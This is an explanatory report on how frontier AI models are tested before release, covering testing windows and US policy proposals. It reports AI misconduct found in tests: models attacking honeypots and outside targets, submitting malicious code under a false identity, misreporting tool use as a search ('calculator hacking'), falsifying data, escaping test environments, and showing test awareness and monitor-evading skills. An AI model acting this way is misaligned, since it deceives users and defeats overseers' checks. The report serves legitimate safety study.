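# Testing new AI models before release: how much is enough, and how readiness is verified

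## What is tested before a new model replaces an old one?

A large language model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and other data, then offers to the public as a chatbot, a coding assistant or part of other companies' products. Developers replace these models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and announced its replacement ten weeks later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A *successor model* is a new or updated model meant to replace or outperform one already in use.

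A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights, rather than from instructions programmed line by line. The developer therefore learns how the model behaves mostly by trying it. Developers run *evaluations*, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and *red-teaming*, in which people or other programs try to make the model fail. They also add *safeguards* such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. At release, the developer reports on the tests in a document called a *system card*.

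### From training run to system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a more capable successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Two OpenAI documents, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), let readers follow the model from training to release.

During training, a developer saves the model at intervals. Each saved version is a *checkpoint* (Anthropic calls it a "snapshot"), and testers can start on an early one while training continues. The model they test may therefore differ somewhat from the one the public gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a compromise in which staff test several snapshots during training, then base the final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. However, the specialists who tested whether that model could help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier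 "helpful-only" snapshot, which had no safeguards and which Anthropic considered representative.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened network isolation and monitoring. The pause came after AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, compromised a third party's systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved in the incident.

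The next stage was *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether it keeps to its instructions and limits) and then go through a period of restricted access. These conditions worked as gates. A *release gate* is a condition that a model must meet before the developer may release it. In January 2025 the evaluation group METR had similarly called on developers, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, to test for dangerous abilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on review before internal deployment.

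Evaluations led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it built and tested stronger safeguards. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that ties levels of dangerous ability to the protections they require. Red-teamers attacked the safeguards and found new ways around them, and OpenAI added protections and kept testing. One measured part of the automated attacks took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Outside groups also ran tests, including the government-run UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which had a "near-final" version for three days.

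OpenAI made the release decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal Safeguards Report for its recommendation, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI first opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It published the system card with the model and revised it on 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, replacing Astra's scores on a set of health tests because the original runs had been misconfigured.

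### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Tests before release check what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. Astra's cybersecurity results show why each needs its own test.

Testers measure a model's ability by removing obstacles and pushing it to do as much as it can. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used, well-protected browser, gave it web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the normal protections. After another 12 hours, it succeeded against the official release. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the firm saw no successful attack on a fully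 hardened target. The two findings are compatible, because a success proves that the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the model had too little time or help. OpenAI treats its own ability results as a lower bound.

Testing a model's tendency to misbehave requires a situation in which it could misbehave but hasn't been told to. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, easier target, called a honeypot, in the systems used to run the test. A well-behaved model would leave the honeypot alone even if it was failing the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made none. The honeypot was about as hard to break into as the easier ExploitGym problems, so Astra's result is evidence about its inclinations and is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

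The honeypot result alone would give too favorable a view of Astra. The UK AI Security Institute also tested much the same tendency, using simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project under a false identity. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this affected its actions.

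Neither kind of test measures how a model responds when a user sets out to extract hacking help, so testers also use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for its predecessor. The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favour because OpenAI built the prompts using automated attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. To offset this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had not been used in Astra's training. These refusal rates are for the model alone. In separate tests of the model together with its filters and monitors, OpenAI found that the old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks, but a search for new methods found some that elicited help with writing exploits.

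Confusing a test of a model's abilities with a test of its safeguards can reverse the conclusion. OpenAI gives its models 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and treats 80% as the level that signals concern. Astra scored 63.3%, but it refused to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises its score to 90%. OpenAI uses this method to get a cautious upper figure because refusals, though desirable in a test of safeguards, hide what a model is able to do.

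### Why a successor needs fresh tests

It is hard to predict where a new model will behave differently from the old one, so reusing old test results is risky, even though it would save time and the results may be a fair guide to much of the new model's behaviour. In a test of breaking out of the kinds of software that confine AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets and Astra against 10. Safeguards that were adequate for Sol may therefore not be enough for Astra.

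Faults also appear, or get worse, in models that are better overall. GPT-5.1 had a habit its predecessor lacked, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking". It used a browser tool to do sums but presented this to the user as a search. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories that OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examined. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic found it less honest under pressure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch.

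Old faults can come back too, since retraining may undo an earlier fix. Developers check for this with *regression testing*, in which they try the attacks that worked on past models on each new one. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no material regression.

Faults that nobody has seen before are harder to test for, because each test needs a specific target. A set of tests' *coverage* is the share of relevant risks, uses and conditions it reaches, and each method adds a different part. Targeted evaluations check for harms that someone has already thought of, including very rare ones. Red-teamers look for what a determined opponent might find. In simulated deployment, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the final answer and has the candidate model write a new one. This covers everyday behaviour that no one thought to write a test for, and OpenAI reports that it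 would have exposed calculator hacking before release. However, the method cannot be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also relies on past conversations, and people may use a more capable model, or one with new tools, differently.

Sometimes only the filters around a model change. Fable and Mythos share identical weights, but Fable is available to everyone with strict biology and cybersecurity filters, while vetted organisations can get Mythos with some of those filters relaxed. Test results for one therefore apply only partly to the other. Filters can also change after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The weights may be the same as at launch, but the launch test results for the filters are out of date.

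### Mature models and mature tests

People who want longer testing often say that a model should be "mature" before release, but the word can also apply to tests. A *mature model* has been shown, by stated evidence, to be ready for a stated use. A *mature test* is one whose makers have checked its validity well enough for people to base a decision on it. An immature test can give misleading results about whether any model is ready.

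Several of the tests in Astra's system card turned out to be immature. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different past flaw that it recalled. OpenAI concluded that familiarity with old flaws might have inflated the score, and built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also did well on that version, which provided better evidence for the same conclusion about its ability.

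A biology test had a different defect. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one always would. Some interim checkpoints inferred this from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". With that hint, blind guessing would score 20% on average, and the level that signalled concern was only 30%. OpenAI is retiring the test. The warning levels for its new biology tests are preliminary, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. They may prove well chosen, but for now a score just below one of them gives little reassurance.

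Time spent testing is a poor measure of maturity in either sense. During its three days with Astra, Apollo Research ran a simulated research task 10,000 times and caught the model falsifying data in 17 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about alignment either way. Apollo cited the short testing window and the model's awareness of the test, and extra days would have dealt only with the first.

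A release decision needs a claim that a specific version of a model, with specific safeguards, fails less often than a stated limit in a specific use. A number of days of testing or a high score is not exact enough. Some of the evidence on Astra comes close. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees with Astra writing the final turn, and an automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting stored data without approval. That is about one task in 1,600, compared with one in 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the result is better evidence about internal use than about public use. This evidence covers the version, the use and the failure rate, but OpenAI did not state a limit for that rate. It justified the release by saying that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At the time of the Fable 5.1 release,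 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Neither statement gives a maximum failure rate that testers could check the model against.

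## How long are new models tested now?

Outside testers get anywhere from no time to several weeks with a new model before its public release. The developer's own testing usually lasts longer, but it overlaps with training and has no clear start date, so outside testing periods are easier to compare.

Testing time can mean three things. *Calendar time* runs from the first outside involvement to the release, *access time* covers the days on which a tester can query the model, and *working time* is the time the tester's staff spend testing. For example, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, but described its evaluation as three weeks of work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

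### The documented windows

Most of the entries below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which miclchen then spot-checked and corrected. These entries are second-hand, though miclchen's list quotes the system card or tester's report behind each figure. The last two entries come directly from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

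| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented window | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch | Calendar time | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | Calendar time | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access time | miclchen |
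| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access time | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | Working time | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Working time | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Working time | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | Calendar time | miclchen |
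| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Working time | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Working time | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Working time | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Working time | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Working time | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days, first access to final report | Access and working time | SecureBio |

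"Working time" in the table means the period over which the work ran. None of these figures measures staff hours, so three days of testing might have involved two people or twenty. The two figures for o3 may be equivalent, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

The early entries in the table don't support the conclusion that testing time fell from months to days. The seven months for GPT-4 include recruitment, and nobody has published how long each expert could use the model. The figure for GPT-4o covers a whole red-teaming programme, in which any one person may have had much less time. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 and then seemed to get no special access to later models. For METR, the testing windows of 2024 and 2025 were an improvement.

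Since the start of 2025, testing windows have ranged from three days to about three weeks of work, with no obvious trend. SecureBio had 8 days with GPT-5.5 and 19 with GPT-6.2 Astra, though the 19 days include the time it took to finish the report. Under EU guidance, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Among the recent models in the table, GPT-5 is the only one a tester could have had for that long, and only if METR kept its access until release day.

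The record is also uneven. Miclchen listed only models with a published testing duration, and outsiders tested many others for undisclosed lengths of time. Both testing windows from the second half of 2026 are for OpenAI models, so they are weak evidence of how long outsiders had with Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion. One complaint about Gemini 3 on Mowshowitz's blog was that Google had not even named its outside testers. Developers may also review testers' own accounts before publication. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it supports outside groups in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

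It is hard to tell which way the reported testing windows are skewed. Companies have more reason to publish a respectable window than an embarrassing one, but testers have reason to mention a window that was too short. The upper end of the range looks fairly reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) put the longest continuous access that one developer had given an outside evaluator at between two and three weeks.

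An outside tester may get no time with a new model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project, and Anthropic afterwards paused some external cybersecurity evaluations. eWeek left open whether that was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had some outside testing, since Anthropic reports that a partner saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

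### The pace of releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after 5.1. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

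OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio received the newer model 22 days before its release, so it had access for nearly a third of that time. Three months of outside testing would have taken longer than the time GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's newest flagship.

Outside testers' results can be published after a model's successor is released. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately adding a way in. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months by the time the paper came out. The publication date does not show when AISI ran the tests or when OpenAI learned the results, so OpenAI may have known much earlier, but customers and other researchers had to wait for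 publication.

The short gap between releases matters more because GPT-6.2 Astra differed from GPT-6 Astra in important ways. It was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, a category covering a model's ability to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and adjusted what the new models refuse.

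### What fits into a week

A week is enough to run existing tests, even at large scale. In three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo did 10,000 runs to look for falsified data and 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified nothing in the control runs.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how quickly a ready-made test can find a problem. The group got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One of its tests checks whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, even with the external biology filters off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full public safeguards had blocked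 the task throughout, so an ordinary user would probably not have got this help. But SecureBio pointed out that someone might bypass the filters with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

Building a new test takes longer, so Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", so it decided against any formal assessment "at this stage". Anthropic therefore released the model without a verdict from one of the outside testers it had invited.

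Tests that depend on laboratory data or on people are slower still. One of the new biology tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra asks a model to predict how a virus and the bacterial DNA it interacts with will evolve together. The test uses data from an experiment that ran for 30 days, with daily sequencing. OpenAI could use the data because scientists had already collected it; the recent testing windows were all too short to run the experiment. For another test, 12 scientists with doctorates first had to answer the questions to give OpenAI a human score for comparison. The slowest evidence comes from *uplift studies*, in which people try laboratory work with a model's help and researchers measure how much difference it makes. OpenAI put Astra in the High category for biology as a precaution and released it without waiting for further uplift studies, though it noted that they might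 change that conclusion.

Long runs are hard to repeat. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours in total, so a tester doing one run after another could repeat it about four times in a week. Running copies in parallel would help, but experts had to supervise each run, and expert time is harder to add than computing power.

AISI ran out of time while testing a related question, whether monitoring systems would catch Astra misbehaving. It completed four tests that did not require the model to act as an agent. These showed that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and could control what it wrote when it did reason. Both abilities might help a model evade a monitor. However, AISI could not complete the tests in which Astra would carry out long tasks under observation, so it made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor.

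The quality of access also affects how much a tester can do in a given number of days. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for only two of the three days it had for testing. It had never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5, and a longer testing window would not have changed this.

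### The tested version and the released version

Giving outside testers more time can mean giving them an earlier checkpoint. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing a checkpoint that predated the release. Red-teamers for GPT-4o tested snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards that were complete to varying degrees. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results for the final version unless it states otherwise, but it notes that outside evaluators tested refusals on an early snapshot, a difference readers could easily miss.

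Later training might remove a fault that the testers found, or add one they had no chance to find. Changes to safeguards, which may come very late, can do the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI couldn't properly test that configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. That seems right about the final fix, but AISI's earlier work still provided some evidence, because it applied to much of the same system.

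SecureBio had more time to retest GPT-6.2 Astra. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November, 11 days before release, and finished its report a week later, so it could check how OpenAI had responded to its finding. The testing time left after the last important change may matter more than the total, because three weeks of testing that end before a major fix give no direct evidence about the fix. Most of the figures in the table don't show how much time was left after the last important change.

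### How developers account for short windows

Developers can reply that an outsider's few days come at the end of a much longer process. xAI evaluated Grok 4.20's safety throughout training, and Anthropic tests successive snapshots of its models. By the time an outside group arrives, company staff may have studied the model for months. The figures in the table therefore don't show the total time spent on testing. But this reply is weaker for people who want independent evidence, because outsiders saw none of the earlier work. Anthropic said AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

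Automation shortens the work as well. OpenAI reports that its newer attack programs find more weaknesses with the same amount of computing, partly because they have access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. OpenAI also relies on outside red-teaming firms that have worked on several launches and need less time to get started because they already know its rules and systems. Four such firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Automation and experienced testers make known kinds of test faster to run, but Apollo had difficulty with Opus 4.6 because it still had to develop the experiments.

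Developers also save time by relying on results from earlier models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI skipped its most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. That shortcut looks reasonable, since Luna was also smaller and cheaper. It would have failed for GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. Earlier models had a perfect record on SecureBio's screening test, but the first version of Astra refused about one request in fifty.

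## What testing do rules and proposals require?

No American federal rule sets a minimum time for testing before release, so the short windows that outside testers had in 2025 and 2026 broke no federal rule. Under an American executive order, the US government would get at most 30 days with a model before release, and a developer may offer less time or none. An EU code of practice gives a similar figure, 20 business days (four weeks), but as the minimum adequate time for most evaluations.

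### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary way for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as the "covered frontier models" to which the order applies, after consulting other officials and using a classified process for measuring hacking ability. A developer can ask during development whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

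The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than the "30 days before release" that news reports often describe. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access lasts or require a test or decision at the end of it.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, an earlier draft from May gave the government more time, up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. None of the plans from Hassabis, Anthropic and OpenAI, described below, calls for months of testing. The rejected draft came closest to requiring it, though 90 days was only the maximum.

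The order's benchmark measures only what a model can do in cyberattacks, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished tests in the same terms. Such a benchmark would not cover SecureBio's discovery that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade DNA screening, or Apollo Research's work on falsified data.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Under the order alone, a developer could release a model immediately after learning from the government that it was exceptionally good at hacking. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a client guide from the law firm Cooley, advises developers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of taking part.

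### An unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, but the administration did not release the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still unreleased. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to AISI because it is part of the British government.

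Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk. One source told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" is clearly defined. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Leaving them out is odd if the aim is to catch problems before release, because a developer can't recall copies of an open model the way it can withdraw a closed one. It also excludes the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington.

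Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints. This would reduce the mismatch between tested and released versions that affected METR's work on GPT-4.5. But a launch-ready model reaches testers late, when the developer has the least time to fix what they find.

Nolan also reported that the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limits on use by the company's own employees. Few governance proposals have dealt with internal deployment, so these restrictions would be unusual. Limiting employee use might hinder testing, though, since developers learn about a new model partly by watching their own staff use it.

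A mix of officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge. The NSA has a leading part, but its deputy director did not name the companies that had joined, according to late August coverage in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This makes it hard to know whether any model released since then, including GPT-6 Astra, went through the review or for how long.

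CAISI, the federal testing centre that had a week to test Claude Opus 4.5, works with developers under separate voluntary agreements. OpenAI's policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, cites these partnerships as one of the foundations for a federal system. The June order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead. It gives CAISI no named role, but lists the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among those the lead agencies should consult.

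### Were GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models held back?

Two events in June 2026 showed that the US government could hold up a model without any power to license it.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and Fortune (2026) quoted it as saying it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Fortune also noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary. OpenAI made clear that it would have preferred a different kind of release.

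The wider launch was set for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. It followed technical testing and talks between officials and OpenAI executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). A White House official disputed that this amounted to a "green light", saying OpenAI needed no permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

Anthropic had less choice, because earlier in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline, since it apparently had no workable way to serve only Americans. The Commerce Department's order used the government's power to control exports and was unrelated to the testing order.

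The reports that both companies had models held back are therefore broadly right. OpenAI delayed a general release because officials asked it to, whereas Anthropic withdrew models already on the market because officials ordered it to. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse, but it had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen a rival lose access to its own customers.

Both cases came before the August framework. None of these accounts gives a test score or a published criterion that GPT-5.6 had to meet before the limits ended. An outsider cannot tell what standard the model met on 9 July that it had not met in June, though the two weeks of restricted access may have been useful.

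### The September accord and the task force

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a further agreement, on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

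The accord's reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves. Such an audit can show that staff followed the company's procedures, but those procedures might still allow a three-day test.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, must settle how the government should handle AI. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group would commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", a wider range of dangers than the June order's benchmark covers. The task force is also building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. According to a White House account,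 it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is too early to expect a required testing period from the task force.

### What the leading developers propose

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that by the summer of 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release. Their plans differ on who would examine the models and what would happen to one that did badly.

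*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published as chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates itself under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above set thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed, a wider scope than the August framework reportedly has. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

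Testers would measure models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and would look for signs that AI agents deceive people or try to get around safety limits. Developers would help write the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them private so developers could not tune their models to pass.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model on the US market would have to pass them. Starting with a testing period and moving to a required standard makes sense if the early tests are immature. But Hassabis gives no pass mark and doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory. He also suggests revising the tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers can replace a flagship model in less time than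 that, but even then the old and new models could face different tests, so their passes would not be quite comparable.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes before they fly. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

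Axios summarised this as an agency with the power to block a release "from Day 1". *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the detailed proposal published alongside the essay, is more cautious. It lists the power to block or deter releases under "possible approaches" and suggests that lawmakers could begin with lighter rules and reconsider as models and evaluators improve.

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A successor model would need a system card if it was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in any of the four risk areas, or if the developer released it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. Exempting successors with similar abilities and safeguards could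 spare developers some pointless work, but someone would still have to test the new model to learn that its abilities are similar.

Under Anthropic's proposal, outside evaluation would start within six months of the law's enactment. Each developer would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would get an unredacted copy of the latest risk report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, and would then publish a review. The proposal does not tie this review to each release. Risk reports would come out every six months, so a developer could release a flagship model and replace it between two reports, in which case the developer's own system card would have to cover that model.

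Anthropic's proposal is the clearest case of using a criterion instead of a fixed testing period. An agency could act if the evaluator lacked "sufficient" time or access to do its work rigorously. Apollo Research had too little time to formally assess Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. If Apollo had been the required evaluator, the agency would have had grounds to act.

The agency could also act in response to missing reports, an unqualified or self-interested evaluator, or a finding that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offers several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. The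 ban would often apply to the developer's next model, since the model that prompted it might already be public.

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require a CAISI test before every covered release. Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision commentary of the same title, found that CAISI could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

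Anthropic's framework therefore gives the agency a reason to act against the developer if an evaluator runs out of time, whereas OpenAI's blueprint leaves the developer free to proceed if CAISI runs out of time. Developers would have more reason to grant early and full access under Anthropic's framework.

Khan also found that the blueprint depends on tests that are not ready. Developers would have to evaluate risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment, loss of control and progress towards AI that improves itself. No agreed method exists for measuring loss of control or self-improvement, and the blueprint does not define its central term, "severe risk". OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it evaluates.

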